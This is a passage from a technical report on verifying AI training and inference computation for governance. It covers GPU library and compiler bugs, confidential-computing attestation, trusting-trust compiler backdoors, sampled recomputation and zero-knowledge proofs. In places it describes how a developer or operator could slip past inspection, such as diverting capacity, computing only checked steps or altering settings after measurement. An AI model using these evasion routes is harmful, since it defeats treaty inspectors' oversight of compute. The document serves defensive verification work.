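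| The output was in a 4-bit format with a scale factor for the whole tensor | CUDA 13.2 Update 1 | CUDA 13.2 Update 2 |
| It computed grouped products on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | CUDA 13.4 | Still open in 13.4 Update 1 |

Some cuBLAS kernels split each sum in a matrix product into s parts and add the partial results. This is mathematically correct, but the kernels could return a wrong answer if s didn't divide the sum's length K and ⌊K/s⌋ was a multiple of the kernel's stage size. For example, with s = 4 and a stage size of 64, a sum of 4,097 terms could be wrong because 4 doesn't divide 4,097 and ⌊4,097/4⌋ = 1,024 is a multiple of 64. Sums of 4,096 terms are safe because 4 divides 4,096, and sums of 4,101 terms are safe because ⌊4,101/4⌋ = 1,025 isn't a multiple of 64. Tests that used only lengths divisible by s would have missed the bug.

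Sums with no terms can arise in training. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradient for an expert's weights is a sum over the tokens that the expert processed. If an expert received no tokens, AB is zero and the library should return βC. cuBLAS instead skipped such products, so the output could keep whatever was already in memory. The feature was experimental at the time.

Most kernel verifiers assume they can examine one kernel on its own, but in the tensor memory error, the result depended on what else was running on the GPU. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Update 3* release notes describe a critical patch for an error of this type. *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2* also contains critical cuBLAS fixes for wrong results, hangs and invalid memory accesses. Since March 2026, NVIDIA has released patches for critical cuBLAS bugs separately from the rest of the toolkit. Users get fixes sooner, but an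 inspector who approves particular versions has more of them to check.

For one of the faults, NVIDIA advised developers to skip certain candidates when choosing a kernel. This works only if the calling software chooses the kernel itself and its developers have read the notes.

Outside researchers have few ways to check these libraries. Wan and colleagues point out that software companies may leave PTX out of a finished product to protect their designs or save space, which leaves PTX verifiers with nothing to analyse. Fuzzing is still possible. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), who work at NVIDIA, present a fuzzer that can measure which machine instructions a test reaches without recompiling the library. They report 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. The fuzzer looks for invalid memory accesses, uninitialised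 reads and data races, so it would not detect a kernel that computes the wrong product without making any of these errors.

### Open kernels and the compiler beneath them

Developers can avoid cuBLAS by using open kernels, such as those built from CUTLASS or written in Triton. SentryWard and RACER found errors in open kernel libraries because their developers could obtain the code, and the libraries' maintainers could then repair it. Open kernels may be slower than cuBLAS, as Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant matrix product was.

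On an NVIDIA GPU, open kernels still go through NVIDIA's closed compiler, as does code written in other open languages. The Rust compiler can produce PTX for NVIDIA GPUs, and the Rust Blog's *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* (2026) explains that the PTX version determines which drivers can load and compile it. Modular, the company behind Mojo, builds a library version of NVIDIA's compiler into its products. Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX* explains that moving to CUDA 13 ended built-in support for older GPUs, because NVIDIA's compiler no longer supported them. Users with older hardware can now supply their own copy of ptxas.

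The compiler inside the driver may also differ from the ptxas that a developer runs in advance. In *Miscompilation of indirect call with an explicitly specified list of call targets*, Wenzel reported that ptxas and another of NVIDIA's compilation routes seemed to produce different code from the same PTX in CUDA 11.1, which is now several years old. In *PTX miscompiled to SASS in a specific case (shared memory buffer index)?*, users who suspect such a difference extract the machine code from the driver's cache and compare it by hand. Anyone who validates the output of ptxas would therefore also have to make sure that the driver runs that output rather than recompiling the PTX.

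More of AMD's stack is public. AMD publishes the source code of its main kernel libraries, rocBLAS and MIOpen, and manuals for its GPUs' machine languages.

| Route | Kernel source public? | Final compiler | Machine language documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS or cuDNN | No | NVIDIA's, closed | Barely |
| CUTLASS | Yes | ptxas, closed | Barely |
| Triton on an NVIDIA GPU | Yes | ptxas, closed | Barely |
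| rocBLAS on an AMD GPU | Yes | LLVM, open | Yes |

A team could start validating compilation down to machine code much more easily on AMD's chips, because it could write a semantics from the manuals instead of guessing one with a debugger. But Lebar's results show that AMD's compiler needs such checks just as much.

### Licence terms and reasons for secrecy

NVIDIA's licence for the CUDA Toolkit has long forbidden users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the software. Developers can use NVIDIA's disassemblers to study the machine code of their own kernels, but the licence prohibits decompiling ptxas or cuBLAS. An official inspector could hardly base an approval on prohibited work, so the inspector would need NVIDIA's consent or a legal right to examine the software.

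NVIDIA has practical reasons to keep SASS private. PTX gives developers a stable target, and the driver can compile old PTX for new chips. As long as outside software doesn't depend on SASS, NVIDIA can redesign it with every generation, as it did when it moved scheduling from the hardware to the compiler to save power and chip area. A full specification would make such changes harder, and competitors could probably learn something about the hardware from it. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep the source code of cuBLAS and cuDNN private, because the libraries' speed is a selling point for its chips.

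Hayes and colleagues argue that secrecy harms users too. Several teams that decoded the instruction set wrote code that ran faster than the output of NVIDIA's compiler, and public documentation would let outsiders find errors and security flaws before they spread.

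## Drivers, firmware and what attestation proves

Even a fully validated SASS program cannot run until other software loads it into GPU memory, gives the chip the addresses of its data and schedules it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a driver on the CPU and firmware on the chip share this work. An error in either can change a program's results without changing its machine code.

### From machine code to a running kernel

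GPU programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical addresses using page tables that the driver sets up. To start a task, the driver writes commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address to a queue and notifies the GPU. A launch command specifies the kernel, its arguments and the number of threads. When the GPU finishes, it increases a counter in memory, which the driver reads to check whether the work is done.

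A theorem about a PTX kernel holds only if the driver launches the kernel under the theorem's stated conditions. The table shows how a fault in each of the driver's tasks could affect the 128 × 30 softmax program.

| Task | Possible fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping memory | The page tables give the weights W and the result Y the same physical memory | The results overwrite the weights, and the next call multiplies by the wrong numbers |
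| Loading kernels | The launch command points to an older version of the kernel | The GPU runs the version with unmasked padding after the developer has replaced it |
| Launching kernels | The command starts three thread blocks of 32 rows instead of four | The last 32 rows of Y keep whatever was already in memory |
| Scheduling | The softmax kernel starts before the matrix product finishes | Some rows use incomplete scores |
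| Compiling PTX at load time | The driver's compiler has a bug that the developer's copy of ptxas doesn't | The GPU runs machine code that nobody has validated |

Real drivers have bugs similar to these invented examples. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (*Honeycomb*, 2023) found five in AMD's open-source GPU driver while modelling how it initialises the chip. In two cases, the driver set up hardware queues with incorrect values. In another two, it switched on a queue before setting all its parameters, and in the last, it accessed a hardware buffer out of bounds. The driver's developers confirmed all five, and Linux has included the fixes since version 5.19.

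### How a Hopper GPU starts in confidential mode

Normally, whoever runs a server can read and change the memory of its GPUs. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. It requires a CPU that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the server's operator can't read it. The user's program, NVIDIA's libraries and the driver run inside this confidential virtual machine.

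*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how an H100 starts in this mode. Together with NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it gives roughly the following sequence.

1. The operator selects confidential mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware erases its memory and blocks most outside access.
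2. The Foundation Security Processor, a small processor on the chip, starts from permanent memory and checks the signature on its own firmware.
3. The driver sends this processor the location of a loader for the GPU System Processor, along with a signature. The security processor copies the loader, checks that NVIDIA signed it and lets it run.
4. The loader copies the resource-manager firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it. This firmware initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
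5. The driver and the system processor agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect their messages and data transfers.
6. A verifier in the virtual machine requests a signed report of what the chip has loaded and compares it with the values NVIDIA expects.
7. If the report passes, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run.

Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the key agreement happens before or after the resource manager starts. NVIDIA normally ships the resource manager firmware with the driver, so a driver update can also replace it.

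The signature in step 6 depends on a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacturing. The GPU combines this secret with cryptographic hashes of its firmware, called measurements, to create the key that signs the report. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The report contains 64 measurement records, and the verifier downloads the reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA designs the chip, signs the firmware, certifies the key and publishes the values that count as correct.

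The protection slows many workloads only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured its overhead on a server with newer B200 GPUs. The overhead was about 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. They did not test whether the protection works.

### What outsiders could find out

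NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's operating-system modules and of nvTrust, a set of supporting tools for attestation. The GPU's firmware, the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that runs alongside the user's program are closed source.

Gu and colleagues worked around this by adding logging to the open modules. They also replaced an encryption library with a modified copy to see which keys the closed CUDA driver used. For the rest, they relied on NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts, which are sometimes inconsistent. According to one NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but according to the patents, another processor, SEC2, does.

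Gu and colleagues also scanned the H100's control registers with the access an untrusted operator would have. Out of about 4.2 million reads in confidential mode, 1,042 returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA hasn't documented most of these registers, so they couldn't tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the system processor, but not the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. Someone who controls the server could change these pointers to repeat, skip or reorder commands, and so affect which operations the GPU carries out, even without being able to read or alter the commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the pointers too.

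The path that carries CUDA kernels and their arguments to the chip matters most to an inspector. Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how NVIDIA protects it, because closed software manages it. They expect launches to go through SEC2, and they found that the system processor communicates only with the driver's operating-system module. But Asad and Grunseid found that each launch takes at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and they attribute the delay to encrypted messages to the system processor. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and NVIDIA hasn't published enough to settle the matter.

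### What the signed report establishes

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A valid report is good evidence for the first two claims but not for the third.

Let F be the firmware on the chip, R the firmware that NVIDIA released, and H the hash function. If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a key certified by NVIDIA signed the report, and that the chip reported

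H(F) = H(R).

Finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. So if the hashes match, the chip measures its firmware accurately, and the signing key is still secret, the chip's firmware is byte-for-byte identical to the reference firmware. For the firmware to work correctly, the reference must also meet a specification of what it should do. NVIDIA hasn't published one, and comparing hashes couldn't test whether the firmware meets it anyway. If the reference firmware contains a bug, every GPU that runs it has the bug and passes attestation.

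The attestation report also doesn't identify the user's program. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft, lists what the H100 measures.

| Measured group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed in manufacturing | Whether debugging is possible; which firmware versions NVIDIA has revoked |
| Firmware stored on the card | Signatures of the firmware; tables for initialising the device |
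| Code supplied by the driver | Signatures of code for the security processors |
| Start-up configuration | Firewalls and debugging interfaces |
| Settings made while running | Production or development mode; isolation between users |

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the results a verifier returns, which include the driver version, the firmware version and whether the measurements matched. They don't include CUDA kernels, model weights or computation graphs. A GPU that runs the approved softmax and one that runs a copy with unmasked padding could therefore produce identical attestation results.

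To identify the program, an inspector needs a second report, from the CPU, containing a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. If these contents include the Python program, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries, the hash covers them. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that on Microsoft's Azure cloud, software in the virtual machine can combine the two reports. But if the driver compiles PTX after the machine starts, the hash covers the PTX and the compiler, not the SASS it produces.

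The hash may also leave out settings that change how the software behaves. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers incomplete measurements perhaps the most likely way for such schemes to fail. Environment variables, for example, must be measured if they affect the computation. ptxas can read some of its settings from environment variables, so an operator who changes them after the measurement may get different machine code from the same approved files.

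An attestation report about one virtual machine does not rule out the presence of others. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If its operator diverts 1% of this capacity to undeclared work, that work takes about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, a limit in one proposed treaty. An inspector would have to account for the whole data centre's capacity as well as check individual reports.

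All of this evidence depends on the manufacturers, since anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification keys could, in principle, produce a valid report for software that no chip ever loaded. In *challenging the boundaries of cc*, the security firm CENSUS assessed H100 machines in Google's cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders couldn't verify the firmware those steps rely on. According to Gloria Z, researchers have documented many attacks on this kind of hardware, some of which defeat its privacy protection.

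### NVIDIA's threat model

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to stop the host, meaning the server and whoever runs it, from reading or altering a user's code and data. They write that it should withstand software attacks, attacks on the encryption, attempts to restore older software, the replaying of old data, and basic physical attacks, such as using a device to record traffic between the CPU and GPU. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

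Confidential mode keeps the operator from tampering with an AI developer's kernels. An inspector may instead have to guard against the developer, and the mode doesn't stop a developer from launching kernels other than those in the approved program. A developer who owns the data centre also has unlimited physical access to the chips, and Gloria Z argues that verification of an international treaty would have to consider physical attacks and collusion by manufacturers.

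Confidential mode also makes it harder to observe what a GPU is doing. NVIDIA disables the performance counters because they could leak information about the user's data, and Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler stops recording CUDA activity. A separate development mode turns the counters back on, and the attestation report records its use.

The threat model doesn't cover mistakes in NVIDIA's own firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur call immutability and formal verification the foundation of a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend. But they don't name a verified component or state a theorem about one.

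### Checking machine code as it loads

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares several designs meant to reduce how much GPU software users must trust. In Graviton, the GPU's command processor, rather than the driver, controls the allocation of memory and other resources. This requires changes to the chip, so its developers could test it only by emulation. HIX moves the driver's most important functions into a protected region of the CPU, but leaves data in GPU memory readable.

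Honeycomb, the system that Mai and colleagues built for an AMD graphics card, needs no changes to the GPU. Before a kernel runs, a validator reads its machine code and checks that

- it never reads a register before setting it;
- every memory access stays within the regions the kernel may use;
- every jump leads to a valid instruction.

Because the validator works on machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler for these properties. In one example, a kernel fills an array with a fixed value, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each entry takes four bytes, so a thread writes to

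address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread).

Blocks are numbered from 0 to 127 and threads from 0 to 255, so the largest offset is 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes. The developer supplies a precondition that the array starts at least 131,076 bytes below the end of the program's private memory, so the validator can conclude that no thread writes past the end. At each launch, a monitor checks that the actual arguments satisfy the precondition.

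This reasoning works well for matrix products, whose addresses follow regular patterns. It fails for an access such as a[b[i]], where the address depends on data, so the developer has to add a check that runs inside the kernel. An SMT solver could handle more cases, but Mai and colleagues chose not to use one because users would then have to trust the solver too, and Z3, for example, has about 525,000 lines of code.

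Two monitors take the driver out of the trusted computing base. The first runs in the user's virtual machine and allows only validated kernels to launch. The second runs beneath the driver, intercepts its communication with the GPU, and blocks any request to map one program's private memory into another program.

With Honeycomb, the language model BERT ran about 2% slower, and training a small GPT model took no longer. The 23 test applications ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Validating the GPT program's 73 kernels took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when the program loaded. Preparing the program took more work because it needed 1,529 preconditions and 44 added checks. Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate preconditions automatically.

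Honeycomb checks where a kernel writes, but not whether it writes the right values. It would accept the softmax with unmasked padding. It would also accept a kernel with XLA's scatter bug, because x[5] and x[261] are both in the program's private memory. But it would stop a kernel from copying model weights into another program's private memory, something LARK's certificates don't rule out. A copy within the program's own memory would still pass.

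Users of Honeycomb must trust the GPU, its signed firmware, the CPU's protection for virtual machines, and the validator and monitors, which haven't been formally proved correct. AMD hadn't published the correct start-up sequence for the card, so Mai and colleagues recorded one from a working machine and studied the driver's source code. Because of technical difficulties, their prototype ran the driver's monitor without the CPU's memory protection.

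Moving the method to NVIDIA GPUs would be difficult because the validator has to recognise every instruction that might access memory or change the order of execution, and outsiders have worked out the meaning of only some of NVIDIA's instructions. NVIDIA's own design keeps the driver in the trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues note that recent research on this design has focused on making it faster. With a compatible CPU, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt traffic in hardware, so data doesn't have to pass through shared buffers, but users still have to trust the GPU's firmware.

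### seL4 and the size of GPU software

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the best-known example of verified system software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets a formal specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. In 2013, members of the team used translation validation to extend the result to the machine code that GCC produced for ARM processors. An outside inspector of NVIDIA's stack would need the same kind of link between source code and machine code.

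GPU software is much larger. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its firmware, so outsiders can't count its lines. Gu and colleagues found 1,588 types of command for the resource manager in NVIDIA's development kit, which suggests that a full specification would be long. The line counts from Mai and colleagues allow a rough comparison with AMD's software.

| Software | Lines of code | Formal proof? |
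|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | About 9,300 | Yes, for the C code |
| Honeycomb's validator and two monitors | About 31,500 | No |
| AMD's GPU driver in Linux, parts needed for one card | About 608,000 | No |
| Linux with that driver, parts needed for one machine | About 1.5 million | No |

Honeycomb's validator and monitors are about three times the size of seL4, so proving them correct seems feasible, especially now that AI agents can write long proofs in weeks. The validator and monitors also depend on about 51,000 lines of supporting Rust code, which would have to be proved correct too or remain trusted without proof. Proving the AMD driver correct would be a far larger project, since the driver has about 65 times as many lines as seL4.

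Only NVIDIA could carry out such a project for the firmware on its chips. Outsiders lack the source code, and the GPU would not load a verified replacement they wrote unless NVIDIA signed it.

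## Checking the computation without trusting the vendor's stack

An outsider can check a chip's results without knowing anything about its firmware. The basic method is to repeat the computation on another machine with different software and compare the results. Computer scientists first developed this method for ordinary compilers, to defend against an attack that reading source code can't reveal.

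### A backdoor with no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how the attack works. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the source code of the next. A compiled compiler can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, which C programmers write as `\v` and computers store as the number 11. To add support for `\v` to a compiler, a programmer writes 11 in the source and compiles it once. The new compiler translates `\v` correctly, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the number exists only in the compiled program.

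Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way. He changed a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler got a compiler that still contained both changes.

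He added that an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode would have worked as well, and that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels. In NVIDIA's stack, ptxas and the GPU's firmware are at those levels. Attacks through compilers also happen in practice. Skrimstad, who built a self-replicating attack for Go, discusses two of them, XcodeGhost and W32/Induc.

### Diverse double-compiling

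*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test for such backdoors. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its supposed source code, and T a second compiler, preferably unrelated to A. Let c(s, X) be the program produced by compiling s with X.

1. Compile s with A and confirm that c(s, A) is identical to A.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
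4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit for bit.

A and B contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if s is the source of A, they are two versions of the same program and should give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with either one should therefore produce A. If A contains a hidden backdoor, the result of steps 2 and 3 won't match A, because those steps don't run A and can't pick up the backdoor.

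The test only works if the compiler is deterministic. A compiler that writes the time or a memory address into its output can fail the comparison even when it has no backdoor, and it is extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless if an attacker may have created it. Step 1 usually detects nondeterminism. T can be slow and may even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect the compilation of s in the same way as those in A. Wheeler first demonstrated the test on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as T. In *Re: diverse double-compilation*, Štikonas (2023) considers the test unnecessary for people who build all their compilers from a tiny initial program, since this already gives them a compiler they can trust.

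Testing ptxas this way would require its source code. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could test proprietary compilers and publish only the hashes, so NVIDIA wouldn't have to release the code to everyone. But a match shows only that a program corresponds to its source. The miscompilations that Lebar found in ptxas are probably ordinary mistakes in its source code, which the test wouldn't detect.

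### Repeating a training step on another chip

An inspector without the compiler's source code can rerun a training step with a different compiler on another manufacturer's chip and check whether the results agree. Even correct results may not match bit for bit because of rounding, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains for an auditor who repeats a GPU computation on a CPU.

One solution is to make every machine round the same way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose pretraining anyone can replay bit for bit, one step at a time, on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips. Its library fixes the order of every sum and never fuses a multiplication with an addition. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so the library makes the other chips do the same. It calculates each random number directly from a seed and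 a position, so the number of threads can't affect it.

The training data also had to be independent of the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues divide it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens and assign window m to worker m mod R, where R is the number of workers. With four workers, window 13 goes to worker 1, and with eight it goes to worker 5. Each training step uses the same windows either way, so a single computer can process them one after another.

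Other methods restrict the checker more or require more records. *EigenAI* (2026) gets deterministic results by requiring a single GPU architecture, but a second run with the same chip and compiler would repeat any miscompilation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method for training that computes in higher precision and logs selected rounding decisions for replay. *DiFR* (2025) addresses services that mix different GPUs and software, where a checker can't expect results to match exactly.

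### How many steps to check

Repeating a whole training run costs about as much as the original, so an inspector would normally check a random sample. If a fraction f of the steps is wrong and every check is reliable, k random checks miss all the wrong steps with probability

(1 − f)^k.

For f = 1% and k = 300, this is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, so the inspector has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one wrong step.

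| Share of steps that are wrong | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

The total number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion steps as for ten thousand. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks.

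The developer must commit to all the results, for example by handing over their hashes, before learning which ones the inspector will check. Otherwise the developer could compute only those steps correctly. The checks must also recognise errors. If each check recognises an incorrect step with probability d, the chance that k checks miss every error rises to (1 − fd)^k, where f is the fraction of steps that are incorrect. With d = 50% and 1% of steps incorrect, 300 checks miss every error 22% of the time, compared with 5% if they recognised every incorrect step they examined.

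Sampling is good at catching a compiler bug that affects every step, but poor at catching a rare bug or a deliberate change to a single step. If one step in 100,000 is wrong, 300 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, so they want many volunteers to check different steps and together cover the whole run.

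### The room that a tolerance leaves

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets a provider use NVIDIA's normal kernels and accepts small differences in the output. The provider runs a model and publishes a commitment to the result. Anyone can repeat the computation and challenge the result if the outputs differ too much. In a dispute, the provider divides the computation graph into N parts and commits to the values that pass between them, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen part until a single operation remains. With N = 10, a graph of 10,000 operations takes four rounds.

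One way to judge the last operation is to calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. The other is to have a committee repeat the operation and compare the difference between the results with the differences Yao and colleagues measured between GPUs. For transformers, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

Yao and colleagues also tried to change models' answers by adding errors small enough to pass the check. They succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model when the check used the calculated limits. They never succeeded against the measured limits, even after making them three times looser. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried, in 32-bit arithmetic. Large models normally use shorter formats, which round more coarsely and so need looser limits.

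The four GPU models used to measure the limits all came from NVIDIA. If ptxas miscompiled an operation in the same way for all of them, their results would match, and a committee using the same GPUs would accept the wrong answer.

### Mistakes that independent programs share

Even two unrelated systems can make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

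Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. One pair, from different universities, failed 2,297 and 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

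One of the shared mistakes involved rounding. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines of 0.9999995 and 0.999998, which a comparison with limited precision may treat as equal.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs, and they don't conclude that writing several versions is useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

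Two tensor stacks may have much more in common than the students' programs did. Moving a PyTorch program from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD one avoids ptxas, but the program may still go through TorchDynamo, TorchInductor and Triton. Separate code bases can also share a fault, as when the Transformers library and vLLM both ignored the same GPT-2 setting. A sampled check can't detect a shared fault, however many times the inspector repeats the check, because d is zero.

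Writing another version has at least become easier. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have led people to experiment with many implementations of one specification. An inspector could have AI models write a simple, slow reference implementation of each operation, though models with similar training may well make similar mistakes.

### A design for governments that distrust each other's chips

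In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper describes an inspection system built around repeated computation. It assumes that two rival governments have signed an AI agreement and that neither trusts a chip it didn't make.

1. Taps on the network cables hash all data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The inspecting government receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
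2. The inspecting government later picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
3. At least three systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the computation and check it against the agreement.
4. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. Otherwise, both sides investigate.

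Each system splits the work between a small "instructor", which handles security, and a fast "executor", which does the computing and can be an ordinary AI accelerator with closed software. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the developer's claimed output, so a compromised executor can't simply copy it. The instructor then compares the executor's output with the claimed one.

Withholding the claim doesn't help if the executor and the original chip share a fault. Two GPUs running code from the same version of ptxas may return the same wrong numbers, and a manufacturer could plant such a fault on purpose, as Thompson did with his compiler. Using different suppliers for the three systems protects against this.

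To deal with rounding, the developer records the chip model, the weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch sizes. Software can then reproduce the original order of addition, even on a different type of chip. Cankaya has shown this for a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator that still needs to be faster.

Each government still has to trust its own instructor. Both must also trust the guards, sensors and inspections that prevent hidden connections around the taps, and the few optical parts that control where data can go. Cankaya thinks the optical parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect. A splitter, for example, can be little more than two glass fibres fused together. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so the governments would need an agreed procedure for finding the cause.

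### An open processor beside the accelerator

A small, auditable processor next to the accelerator could also check the computation. Petrie and Aarne propose one in a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In the most robust version, all data and instructions must pass through the processor to reach the accelerator, and a sealed enclosure protects both. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box and recompute part of its work.

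Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to match one of the 192 multiprocessors on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the chip's work. They roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second. If the processor repeated one whole kernel in 192, it would complete a check every 19 seconds and 300 checks in about an hour and a half.

They suggest recomputing a random portion of each result instead. This would quickly reveal an error that affects every entry, such as unmasked padding in a softmax, but would rarely find an isolated one. In XLA's scatter bug, only one of the array's 300 entries was wrong, so a check of one random entry would miss it 299 times out of 300.

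Because the design would be open, outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result. Users would still have to trust the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne believe state attackers could probably break even the best existing enclosures. Users would also have to trust the processor's readings of the accelerator's memory, which an attacker might falsify in transit. Finally, they would have to trust the people who authorise updates, though an update could require signatures from several parties to limit any one person's power.

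### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an inspector that an output is correct without revealing the weights, and the inspector doesn't have to repeat the computation. Let C be a public description of the model's calculation, x the input, y the output, and w the private data, including the weights and all intermediate values. The proof shows that the developer knows a w for which

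C(x, w) = y.

If the developer has already committed to the weights, the proof can also show that w contains those weights. It doesn't matter which compiler, driver or chip produced y, because a wrong output would have no valid proof. The inspector has to trust the cryptography, the program that checks the proof, and C.

The main obstacle is the computing time a proof takes. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU can run the pass in under a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times longer or more. Provers have probably become faster, but Cankaya's 2026 estimates still start from this figure.

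Proving only a sample of requests makes the amount of computation more manageable. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that serves 17 billion requests a day. If 100 more GPUs produced proofs at zkLLM's speed, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, which assumes that zkLLM's scaling continues far beyond the sizes its developers tested.

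Most of these systems also calculate with whole numbers instead of floats, so they prove the output of a slightly different model. The difference is usually small. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.520 to 6.528. But even a small difference can change which token a model picks. Reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

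Before anyone can prove anything about a PyTorch model, a compiler has to translate the model into C, usually a circuit of additions and multiplications. A mistake in this translation brings back the original problem. If C includes the two unmasked columns of the padded softmax, the developer can produce a valid proof of the wrong probabilities.

A circuit can also be too permissive. Suppose it has to establish that 7 divided by 4, rounded down, is 1. Circuits can't divide directly, so the developer supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

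7 = 4q + r  and  0 ≤ r < 4.

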